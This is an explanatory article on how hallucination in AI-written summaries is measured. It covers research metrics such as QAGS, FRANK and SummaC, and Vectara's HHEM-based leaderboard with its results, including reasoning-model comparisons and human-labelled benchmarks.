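# Measuring hallucination in AI summaries: Vectara's leaderboard and the faithfulness metrics behind it

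## What is an unfaithful summary, and how did researchers learn to detect one?

When a language model summarises a document, it sometimes includes information that the document does not contain. It may swap two names or invent a plausible detail. Researchers call such content a hallucination. They call a summary *faithful* when the source document supports everything in it. This property is also called "factual consistency" or "groundedness".

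Companies and researchers now rank language models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Checking thousands of summaries by hand is slow and expensive, so the rankings rely on a *detector*, an automatic method for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. Today's detectors draw heavily on research from around 2020 and 2021 on news summaries. The most relevant work here is QAGS, which checks a summary using questions about it; SummaC, which checks it sentence by sentence against the source; and FRANK, a collection of summaries in which people marked and classified the errors.

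### Faithful is not the same as true

A summary is faithful if its source document supports everything in it. *Factuality* is whether the summary's claims are true, regardless of what the source contains. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a news article reporting that Zac Goldsmith has won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election. One system's summary put it in 2016, which is correct but unfaithful, because nobody could learn it from the article. The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin", which is neither faithful nor true.

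Another system's summary of that article described Sadiq Khan as a former mayor of London. The article mentions Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival but gives no basis for calling him a former mayor. Maynez and colleagues call this an *intrinsic* hallucination because the system misrepresented material from the source. The year 2016 is an *extrinsic* hallucination because the system added it from outside the source. Later papers define the terms slightly differently. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), for instance, calls content intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it merely lacks support there. Most cases get the same label under either definition.

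Extrinsic errors were by far the more common kind in the early systems. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries, and had three annotators judge the output of four systems. Between 73% and 79% of the systems' summaries contained a hallucination, as did 77% of the summaries written by the BBC's journalists. The journalists' figure was so high because XSum uses each article's opening sentence as its summary, and that sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article does not repeat. The journalists' additions were presumably true, but over 90% of the systems' extrinsic additions were false.

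Researchers have not settled whether a true statement that the source does not support should count as an error in a summary. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions were acceptable if they made the summary better. The choice affects how human writers compare with models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On a dataset that pairs scientific papers with news reports about them, the reports served as the human summaries. They scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone, but their scores recovered when the check could draw on outside knowledge. Human writers had more often added correct background on purpose. The methods described below all take the strict view and count any statement the source does not support as an error, even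 if it is true.

### From shared words to entailment

ROUGE, the standard automatic score for summaries, counts the words and short word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. It isn't calculated from the source, and a small change can reverse a summary's meaning while leaving the count almost the same. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) gives the example of a sentence about someone writing a paper in Vancouver. Adding "not" reverses the meaning, but the two versions share nearly every word.

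A better starting point is *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In practice, researchers use a looser definition, which requires only that a person who read the first text would conclude that the second is most likely true. Entailment in one direction doesn't guarantee it in the other. For example, "The council approved the bridge on Tuesday" entails "The council approved the bridge", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. Natural language inference (NLI) models take a premise and a hypothesis and estimate the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

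With the source as premise and the summary as hypothesis, an NLI model becomes a rough detector. When Maynez and colleagues tried this on their XSum summaries, the entailment scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgments of faithfulness, against 0.20 for the best version of ROUGE. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement in ranking, and 0 is none.)

### QAGS: questions as a test

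Wang and colleagues used reading comprehension to detect unfaithful summaries. If a summary is faithful, a question about it should get the same answer from the summary as from the source. Their metric, QAGS (pronounced "kags"), works in three steps.

1. **Write questions from the summary.** A program picks out ten names and noun phrases, and a language model writes questions to which those phrases would be the answers. It drafts 100 questions. QAGS throws out duplicates, very short questions and those that its answering model finds unanswerable, then keeps the 20 most probable.
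2. **Answer each question twice.** A second model looks for the answer in the source and then, separately, in the summary. Each time it either selects a phrase from the text or returns "unanswerable".
3. **Compare the answers.** Each pair gets a score for the words it has in common, from 0 for no shared word to 1 for identical answers. "Friday" against "Friday afternoon" gets 0.67. The mean over all the questions is the QAGS score.

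Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a report on a rugby match. In the summary, Kevin Sinfield scores his first try of the season. When asked who scored their first try, the answering model returns "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, so the pair scores 0. A question about who was sent to Leeds gets "Ryan Hall" from the summary and no answer from the article, which also scores 0. A third question, on the number of matches, gets "six matches" from both. If these were the only questions, the summary would score one third. Unlike a score alone, the failed questions also show a reader which words in the summary are wrong.

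Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, the two datasets used in nearly all the work of this period. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with bullet-point highlights written by editors, and XSum pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Crowd workers judged each sentence of 235 summaries from CNN/DailyMail and 239 from XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation between QAGS and the human judgments was 0.545, compared with 0.297 for the next best metric. On XSum, the correlation was a weak 0.175, though still higher than the 0.132 for the best version of ROUGE.

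The two results differ for several reasons. XSum summaries stray further from the wording of their articles, which makes answers harder to find. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, found that 39% of the words in a sample of XSum reference summaries were absent from the source, against 17% for CNN/DailyMail. Wang and colleagues checked 400 of the XSum questions by hand and found that the model had answered 32.5% of them wrongly from the article. In another 8%, both answers were right but worded too differently for the comparison to match them. One-sentence summaries also contain few phrases to ask about, so many of the questions were nearly identical. People found XSum hard too, with agreement among the crowd workers at 0.34, against 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail. No metric can correlate well with such noisy judgments.

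### FRANK: a map of the errors

By 2021 there were several such metrics, each tested by its inventors on their own data. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, built a common test for them. FRANK does not detect anything. It is a typology of errors together with a set of summaries that people labelled according to it, and its use is to show how good a detector is. (Pagnoni and colleagues write "factuality", but they treat the article as the only ground truth, so what their annotators judged was faithfulness.)

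The typology has three main groups. Suppose the source reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak.

- *Semantic frame errors* sit inside a single statement. The summary has the regulator rejecting the vaccine (wrong relation), approving a COVID-19 vaccine (wrong entity), or approving the Ebola vaccine in 2014 (wrong circumstance).
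- *Discourse errors* lie in the links between statements. The source has scientists sequencing the virus's DNA first and running successful trials last, and the summary reverses the order. A pronoun that points to the wrong person also belongs here.
- *Content verifiability errors* leave nothing to check against. The summary mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the source never brings up, or its grammar is so broken that the sentence has no clear meaning.

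The 2,250 summaries came from five systems that each summarised 250 CNN/DailyMail articles and four that each summarised 250 XSum articles. The systems ranged from early recurrent neural networks to pretrained models such as BART, which learn from large amounts of general text before anyone trains them to summarise. Three crowd workers checked every sentence for errors and named the type of any they found. On a sample of 201 items, their majority verdicts closely matched an expert's (a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). Breaking the judgment into small, well-defined decisions seems to have helped a lot, since an earlier project had reached only 0.65 with three workers.

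The annotators found at least one error in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum ones. On CNN/DailyMail, the oldest system made errors in 74% of its summaries, compared with 27% for BART and 26% for a system older than BART that mostly copied sentences from the article. On XSum, even the best system made errors in 83% of its summaries. Wrong entities and bad pronouns were the most common errors on CNN/DailyMail, while the most common on XSum was material from outside the article, as in the earlier study.

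The metrics performed poorly. Pagnoni and colleagues noticed that a metric can look accurate merely because it gives low scores to all of a weak system's output, without distinguishing that system's good summaries from its bad ones. They therefore removed the effect of system and dataset from the correlations, and the correlations that remained were all small. BERTScore, a general measure of similarity between texts, had the highest at 0.27. FactCC, an entailment model trained on artificially corrupted summaries, reached 0.20, followed by ROUGE at 0.14 and QAGS at 0.06.

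That is far below 0.545. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on CNN/DailyMail summaries from a single system without pretraining, and FRANK showed that QAGS does better on such systems than on pretrained ones. But even on the CNN/DailyMail half of FRANK, the figure was only 0.13. Under FRANK's typology, QAGS was most sensitive to semantic frame errors, which fits a method based on questions about names and things. It failed on discourse errors, such as two events in the wrong order, which a question like "Who was sent to Leeds?" will not expose.

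### SummaC: checking sentence by sentence

NLI models were close to human performance at judging entailment, but one early attempt to find unfaithful summaries with an off-the-shelf model got 52% right, about the same as guessing. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed this to a mismatch in text length. NLI models learn from pairs of single sentences, and researchers had been giving them whole articles. In one of their examples, a model given a full document and a three-sentence summary produced a 0.91 probability of entailment, although nothing in the document supported the third sentence. When the same model compared that sentence with each document sentence separately, its highest score was 0.04.

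SummaC therefore splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. The result is a matrix of entailment scores, with a row for each source sentence and a column for each summary sentence. Here is a small one with invented numbers:

| Source sentence | Summary: "The council approved a new bridge." | Summary: "Construction will start in May." |
|---|---|---|
| On Tuesday the council approved plans for a new bridge. | 0.96 | 0.02 |
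| Work will begin in March. | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| The bridge will cost £4 million. | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| **Highest in column** | **0.96** | **0.06** |

The simpler version, SummaC-ZS (for "zero-shot", because it needs no training of its own), takes the highest score in each column, which is the strongest support for that summary sentence from any single source sentence. It then averages these scores, which gives (0.96 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.51. Without the sentence about May, the score would be 0.96. The user picks a threshold and flags every summary that scores below it.

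The example also shows some weaknesses of the method. Averaging can hide a low score, since a summary with nine sentences at 0.96 and one at 0.06 would score 0.87 and probably pass. A summary sentence that merges two source sentences, such as "The council approved a £4 million bridge", is faithful, but no single source sentence entails it. And because the matrix holds only entailment scores, it doesn't distinguish a contradicted date from an unsupported one.

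Taking the maximum also means that one mistaken high score from the NLI model is enough for an unsupported sentence to pass. The second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column instead. It divides the score range into bins and counts the scores in each. With five equal bins from 0 to 1, the first column above becomes (2, 0, 0, 0, 1) and the second (3, 0, 0, 0, 0). A small convolutional layer, in effect one learned weight per bin, turns each list into a single number, and the mean of those numbers is the summary's score. The actual model uses 50 bins. Laban and colleagues trained the weights on 10,000 of FactCC's examples, half of them artificially corrupted.

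They also assembled a benchmark, confusingly called SummaC as well, from six existing datasets of human judgments. FRANK is one of them and the XSum annotations of Maynez and colleagues are another. The share of faithful summaries in these sets runs from under 7% to over 90%, which makes plain accuracy useless. Where 90% of the summaries are faithful, a detector that approves everything is right 90% of the time and catches nothing. Laban and colleagues used *balanced accuracy* instead, the average of a detector's accuracy on the faithful summaries and its accuracy on the unfaithful ones:

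balanced accuracy = ½ × (faithful summaries passed / all faithful summaries + unfaithful summaries flagged / all unfaithful summaries)

The detector that approves everything gets ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing.

SummaC-Conv averaged 74.4% across the six datasets, and SummaC-ZS averaged 72.1%. QuestEval, a question-answering metric like QAGS, averaged 69.4%, and an NLI model applied to whole documents averaged 61.3%. SummaC-Conv's scores varied widely between datasets, with 89.5% on one and 62.7% on another. It was also faster than the question-answering methods, processing about 430 documents a minute compared with their 20 to 40.

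The case for splitting is weaker than those headline figures suggest, though. With an NLI model trained on one standard dataset, comparing sentence pairs instead of whole texts raised the zero-shot score from 56.4% to 70.3%. With the stronger NLI model that Laban and colleagues adopted as their default, the score was 72.1% either way. Much of the gain therefore came from better entailment models, and splitting mainly helped the weaker ones. SummaC also did not settle whether entailment or question answering works better. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tuned each component of a question-answering metric, outperformed the best entailment method on the SummaC benchmark, and found that combining the two signals works better than using either alone.

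### Old summaries, new models

QAGS and SummaC both break a summary into pieces and look for support for each piece in the source, and neither needs a reference summary written by a person. Both can be gamed by copying sentences from the source. A summary made this way gets a near-perfect score even if it is dull or incomplete, so a high score is evidence only of faithfulness.

Researchers still use this work. *Thomson* (2026), a report on building new language models, evaluates them on two of the SummaC benchmark's test sets. In *LLM-ReSum* (2026), the trained version of SummaC still agreed best with human ratings of consistency on a standard set of news summaries, though its agreement on patents was negligible. HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard, builds on this research, and Vectara's *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models* compared HHEM with both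 versions of SummaC at its launch.

Long documents are one known difficulty for faithfulness metrics. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries of stories, court judgments and research papers without changing their meaning. The scores still changed on all six metrics they tried, including both versions of SummaC.

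The more serious limit is that researchers built and tested these methods only on summaries from models older than ChatGPT, many of them from models that made crude mistakes. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, pooled nine labelled datasets and sorted the summaries by the generation of the system that wrote them. On CNN/DailyMail, SummaC-Conv's balanced accuracy was 78.9% for the oldest systems and 70.3% for BART and its contemporaries. QAFactEval's fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. The average drop was about ten points, which Tang and colleagues think happened because old systems made obvious errors, such as repeating themselves, and newer ones make subtler errors. There was no such pattern on XSum, where SummaC-Conv stayed at about 67%.

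Even these figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy in practice, because Tang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled examples, which someone checking new summaries does not have. With a single threshold for all the newer summaries, SummaC-Conv scored 61.0% on CNN/DailyMail. None of the pooled summaries came from ChatGPT or any later model. *FaithBench* (2024) did test detectors on summaries from such models, and they got only about half of a deliberately difficult set right.

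## How does Vectara's leaderboard work, and what does it report?

Vectara sells software for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from retrieved documents instead of from memory. In November 2023 the company released HHEM, a hallucination detector that anyone could download, and used it to rank eleven language models by how often they hallucinated in summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025), a paper from Vectara and the University of Waterloo, reports that the ranking covered more than 130 models by May 2025.

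Vectara chose summaries because a model in a RAG system does a similar job when it reads and condenses what a search has found. Summaries are also easier to check than answers from memory, since the source is at hand. Vectara also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells access to HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, and it includes its own language models in the ranking. One of them, Mockingbird-2-Echo, was fifth in August 2025, according to a copy of the project's README (its description page on GitHub) in Ecosyste.ms' *hallucination-leaderboard*.

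### From article to hallucination rate

The procedure has three steps.

1. Vectara gives the model an article and a prompt asking for a summary based only on that text.
2. HHEM compares the summary with the article and produces a score from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support).
3. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination.

The published rate is then

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 / summaries the model produced

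Each summary counts once toward the hallucination rate, so one with a single invented adjective counts as much as one with five invented facts. Vectara also publishes each model's average summary length and its answer rate, which is the share of articles it summarised instead of refusing. Refusals don't count as hallucinations.

In 2023, HHEM flagged a summary written by PaLM, a Google model. The source was a 35-word news item about plants that police had found in a warehouse near Ashbourne, in what they called "an elaborate grow house". PaLM wrote that the police had found cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000. The item doesn't name the plant, though cannabis is a reasonable guess, and it gives no basis for the £100,000 estimate.

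### HHEM, a small classifier

Simon Mark Hughes led the work on the original version of HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model. HHEM closely resembles the entailment models behind SummaC. Vectara started from DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model from Microsoft, and trained it to recognise entailment. The company then trained it further on FEVER and VitaminC, which pair claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and on PAWS, which contains pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. Unlike SummaC, which compares sentences pair by pair, HHEM takes the whole source and the whole summary together and produces one number.

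Some test pairs that Vectara published for a later version, HHEM-2.1-Open, show what the number means:

| Source | Summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I am in California | I am in United States. | 0.65 |
| I am in United States | I am in California. | 0.13 |
| The capital of France is Berlin. | The capital of France is Paris. | 0.01 |
| Mark Wahlberg was a fan of Manny. | Manny was a fan of Mark Wahlberg. | 0.05 |

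The scores depend on direction, as entailment does. They also follow the strict view of faithfulness, since the statement about Paris scores near zero even though it is true. The last pair resembles a real error from 2023, when a model reversed who admired whom in an article about the boxer Manny Pacquiao. Anyone in California is certainly in the United States, yet the first pair passes by only 0.15, so the exact score can mislead.

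The usual alternative is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to decide whether a summary is faithful. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* objected that such judges are slow and expensive, and that a model may be too lenient towards text from a model like itself. In Vectara's measurements, HHEM-2.1 took 0.6 seconds to process a text of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) on a consumer graphics card, while a method that used GPT-4 as judge could take 35 seconds. Vectara also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave very different results as judges from those earlier researchers had reported with the same prompt, and suspected that OpenAI's updates were the cause. A fixed classifier avoids that problem as long as Vectara keeps the same version, but it gives only a score, without an explanation.

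### Which version scored which board?

Vectara has changed the version of HHEM it uses several times. HHEM-1.0, with 184 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), could process only 512 tokens of source and summary combined, or somewhat under 400 English words. A quarter of the texts on the original board were longer than 424 words, so HHEM-1.0 probably didn't process the end of them.

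HHEM-2.0, released in April 2024, removed the fixed limit and added French and German. HHEM-2.1 was more accurate. Vectara illustrated the change with a summary that named a director and two writers for the film *Boyhood*, although the source named none. The summary's score fell from 0.98 with HHEM-1.0 to 0.26 with HHEM-2.1. The company kept HHEM-2.1 for customers and released a free version, HHEM-2.1-Open, which has 110 million parameters, handles only English and runs on an ordinary computer. The later HHEM-2.3, also commercial, covers eleven languages and handles long texts better.

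Vectara's own documents conflict on which of these produced the rankings. Tamber and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the board relied on HHEM-2.1-Open. The August 2025 README names the commercial HHEM-2.1 and describes the open model as a variant of it. The README is probably right, since it accompanied the results and agrees with the company's announcement of HHEM-2.1. For the current board, Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* names HHEM-2.3, as does *hallucination-leaderboard*, a May 2026 profile of the project by the software agency DEV.co. In its post on the November 2025 relaunch, Vectara mentioned only its "commercial strength" detector.

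The difference matters to anyone who wants to reproduce the rankings with the free model, because in Vectara's tests on one set of news summaries HHEM-2.3 caught at least twice as large a share of the hallucinations. A change of detector can also reorder the models. Compare the rates for five early models in November 2023, under HHEM-1.0, with their rates in August 2025, under HHEM-2.1:

| Model | HHEM-1.0 | HHEM-2.1 |
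|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

All five models have exactly the same average summary length and answer rate in both tables, so Vectara almost certainly re-scored the old summaries. If so, re-scoring alone doubled Claude 2's hallucination rate and cut GPT-4's by two fifths.

### The texts and the prompt

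The original dataset had about 1,000 texts, mainly from CNN and the Daily Mail, with others from sources such as the BBC and Wikipedia. Tamber and colleagues report that the median length was about 217 words and that a quarter of the texts had 42 words or fewer, about the length of the Ashbourne item. Vectara published the texts and the models' summaries, so anyone could look up the summaries HHEM had flagged.

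By 2025 this test had become too easy to separate the leading models. On the August 2025 board, 25 models had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 1.9%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, had a rate of 1.9%, compared with 1.4% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, a difference of five summaries in 1,000.

For the relaunch, Vectara assembled 7,731 new articles of up to 32,000 tokens in ten fields: technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. It classified 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. Its example of a simple text is a news feature about panic attacks, and its example of a complex one is a page from a chip manual that explains how the signals on sixteen pins determine the way a device starts up. Hallucination rates were higher on the complex articles and generally rose with length.

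Vectara keeps the new articles private so that developers cannot tune their models to them. As a result, outsiders can no longer check the flagged summaries against their sources.

The prompt also changed. The original told the model it was a chatbot answering questions, and instructed it to stick to the passage and summarise the core information concisely. The new prompt is a list of rules. The model must use only the passage, without inferring anything or drawing on its own knowledge. It must keep the passage's tone, leave out any preamble, and limit the summary to 20% of the passage's length. If it cannot summarise the text, it should reply with a fixed sentence.

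Two of the rules matter, though Vectara calls the difference slight. The ban on inference makes explicit that a model should not turn "plants" into "cannabis". The length limit makes models compress short texts much more, and would allow only seven words for the Ashbourne item.

### Results from 2023 to 2025

| Date | Texts | Detector | Some reported rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 1,000, mostly short | HHEM-1.0 | GPT-4 3.0%, Claude 2 8.5%, PaLM 12.1%, Palm-Chat 27.2% |
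| August 2025 | about 1,000, mostly short | HHEM-2.1 | Finix-S1-32B 0.6%, GPT-5 (high) 1.4%, Claude Opus 4.1 4.2%, Falcon-7B 29.9% |
| November 2025 | 7,731, up to 32,000 tokens | HHEM-2.3 | Gemini-2.5-flash-lite 3.3%, Gemini-3-pro 13.6% |

In the first edition, GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate and Palm-Chat, the chat version of PaLM, had by far the highest. Palm-Chat's summaries averaged 221 words, nearly three times the length of GPT-4's, and much of the extra text had no basis in the source. When given one sentence about the Bollywood choreographer Veeru Devgan, it produced a paragraph about his family and career and credited him with a film that someone else had directed.

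By August 2025 the best models had hallucination rates below 1%. Finix-S1-32B, from China's Ant Group, had the lowest, and most of the models with the highest rates were small or old. The relaunch raised the rates and changed the ranking. Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, now had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM were close behind. Google's new flagship, Gemini-3-pro, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25.

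### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Vectara found that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, hallucinated more in summaries than V3, its predecessor without reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reports rates of 14.3% for R1 and 3.9% for V3. This may be surprising, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps with mathematics and programming and gives the model a chance to check its work.

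Vectara also scored the two models with LLM judges, using a method from Google that averages the verdicts of several models. The judges also rated R1 worse, but by a much smaller margin. Depending on the judges, R1's rate was between 3.1% and 4.4%, and V3's was between 2.0% and 3.0%. HHEM also flagged OpenAI's reasoning model o1 more often than GPT-4o (2.4% against 1.5%), but every combination of judges flagged o1 less often. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning makes models less faithful.

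The August 2025 board allows more comparisons. All the rates below are for the original short texts.

| Little or no reasoning | Rate | More reasoning | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% |
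| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 8.0% | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 7.7% |
| o4-mini, low setting | 6.8% | o4-mini, high setting | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal setting | 4.9% | GPT-5, high setting | 1.4% |

Only the first two pairs show a large increase. The next three differences are under one point, so each comes to fewer than ten summaries. The gap between DeepSeek's models closed in their updated versions, partly because V3 got worse. The last two rows are the most informative because each compares the same model at different settings, and in both, more reasoning went with fewer hallucinations. Reasoning alone does not explain R1's result, since OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, had a rate of only 0.8% at its high setting, while the larger o3 had a rate of 6.8%.

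In *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, Vectara reached a similar view after giving V3 the reasoning that R1 had written for each article and telling V3 to use it in writing the summary. If the reasoning were introducing false material, V3's hallucination rate should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara instead told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. The training that taught R1 to reason may still have changed how it writes summaries, whatever its intermediate steps contain, and Vectara suggested that R1's training might be responsible for its hallucinations.

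Its main hypothesis was that R1 was "overhelping" by adding background to help the reader. Given a short text about the television show *Weekly Idol*, R1 called the show South Korean, which is true but not in the text. In its summary of the Ashbourne item, R1 wrote "cannabis", as PaLM had, but did not repeat the £100,000 figure.

To test this, Vectara drew a random sample of 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people then checked both summaries of each article. They marked additions that the article didn't support as benign if world knowledge or common sense supported them.

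| | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

These counts are not general hallucination rates, because Vectara sampled only articles where HHEM's verdicts on the two models' summaries differed, and R1's summary must have been the flagged one in most of them. But the counts do support the hypothesis, because R1's excess in this sample consisted almost entirely of benign cases, meaning additions that a reader might accept as true. Without those cases, the two models are almost level, at 13 and 12.

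This probably also explains why the gap between R1 and V3 was smaller when LLMs judged the summaries. In the same sample, an LLM judge with a simple prompt agreed with the human verdicts on only 14% of R1's summaries, mostly because it didn't flag benign additions. R1's hallucination rate is nearly four times V3's if every unsupported detail counts, but about one and a half times V3's by the judges' more lenient standard. For someone summarising a contract, the strict count may be the right one, since even a plausible addition could misstate the terms.

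When Vectara relaunched the leaderboard, it pointed out that several "thinking models", including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, had hallucination rates above 10% on the new articles. Those models differ from the leaders in many ways besides reasoning, including their developers, their size and how much they tend to write. A better test of reasoning's effect would be to run one model on the new articles at several reasoning settings, as the older leaderboard did for GPT-5 with the old ones.

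## How often do the detectors agree with human readers?

Vectara's leaderboard uses one language model to grade others, and the grader can also make mistakes. Vectara argues in its README that detecting hallucinations is much easier than avoiding them, because detection requires little knowledge of the world, only an understanding of the language in the source and the summary. It says a detector can replace human readers as long as its ratings correlate highly with theirs.

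Researchers have compared the detectors' verdicts with people's labels for the same summaries. The free version of HHEM does only moderately well, with an average balanced accuracy of 65.8% on four datasets. That figure is uncertain because the human labels also contain errors.

### RAGTruth: 17,790 labelled responses

In *RAGTruth* (2024), Niu, Wu and colleagues describe a widely used set of human labels. They gave six models three tasks:

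- answering 989 everyday questions, each from three retrieved passages
- writing overviews of 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp data and customer reviews
- summarising 943 news articles

Two annotators read each response and marked the exact words that the source contradicted or did not support. They classified each error as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition, and as evident or subtle. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says weeks 24 to 30 give the best pictures. A model's response said the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32, which the annotators marked as an evident conflict. They also counted additions that may be true as hallucinations, but gave them an extra tag so that other researchers could exclude them.

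The annotators found at least one hallucination in 43% of the responses. The rates below follow from their counts.

| Model | Questions | Yelp overviews | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 26% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 5% | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32% | 84% | 22% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40% | 95% | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52% | 86% | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 93% | 65% |

The overviews had the highest rates, partly because models misread the structured data. For example, some took a blank field to mean "no". In the news summaries, errors were more common near the end and in summaries of longer articles.

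Niu and colleagues then trained a detector on most of these labels, starting from Llama 2 13B, and compared it with GPT-4 Turbo as an LLM judge. GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.6% of the unfaithful test summaries (its *recall*), but only 31.5% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful (its *precision*). The trained detector had a recall of 54.9% and a precision of 64.0%. Across all three tasks, the trained detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 78.7%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4 Turbo.

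The trained detector had an advantage because it had learned from the same annotators' labels for the same six models. HHEM-2.1-Open has some of that advantage too because, according to Tamber and colleagues, Vectara trained it partly on RAGTruth.

LLM judges have since caught up with trained detectors. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge with a trained 7-billion-parameter detector. The detector still scored higher on RAGTruth's questions, with an F1 of 67.1% against the judge's 61.7%, but the judge scored higher on a new set of questions with longer sources, with 69.4% against 66.3%.

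### FaithBench: a deliberately hard test

Researchers from Vectara and several universities built *FaithBench* from the leaderboard's own articles and summaries. They ran five detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o as a judge, on summaries from ten models. They looked for articles where the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing unsuitable texts, they had 75 articles and 750 summaries.

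Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect words and gave them one of three labels:

- *Unwanted*: a clear hallucination that the source contradicts, or that neither the source nor general knowledge supports. The £100,000 of cannabis in PaLM's summary would probably belong here.
- *Benign*: a clear hallucination that a reader would accept as true or reasonable, as in Vectara's comparison of DeepSeek's models. The word "cannabis" alone might qualify.
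- *Questionable*: a case where the answer may depend on whom you ask.

Each summary received the worst label any annotator gave it, or "consistent" if it had no marks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the annotators' agreement was 0.75 for the consistent and unwanted labels. It fell to 0.58 when questionable cases were counted as a third class. These figures came after discussion, and agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance.

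The choice of labels also affects how the models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries, which tied it for third among the ten models. Including benign and questionable cases raised its rate to 83% and moved it to seventh.

In the detector test, summaries labeled unwanted or questionable counted as hallucinated, and those labeled benign or consistent counted as acceptable. The best balanced accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. It came from RAGAS, a method in which GPT-4o checks a summary claim by claim. The commercial HHEM-2.1 got 55.3%, and HHEM-2.1-Open got 52.0%. For most detectors, the mistakes were mainly unwanted hallucinations that they had labeled consistent.

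The way the articles were chosen lowers these scores. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, at least two are wrong, so their average accuracy on it can't exceed 60%. The selection also left out many easy summaries that all five would have judged correctly. HHEM-2.1-Open would therefore do better on an ordinary sample. But detectors that weren't used in the selection also scored poorly, such as AlignScore at between 51% and 52%, so these summaries seem to be hard for detectors in general.

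### HHEM on four datasets

Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on FaithBench and three other datasets: AggreFact (news summaries from models older than ChatGPT), the news summaries in RAGTruth, and TofuEval (meeting summaries). The table shows each detector's balanced accuracy when it judged a whole summary at once.

| Detector | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
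| HHEM-1.0 | 78.9% | 53.4% | 56.5% | 50.5% | 59.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
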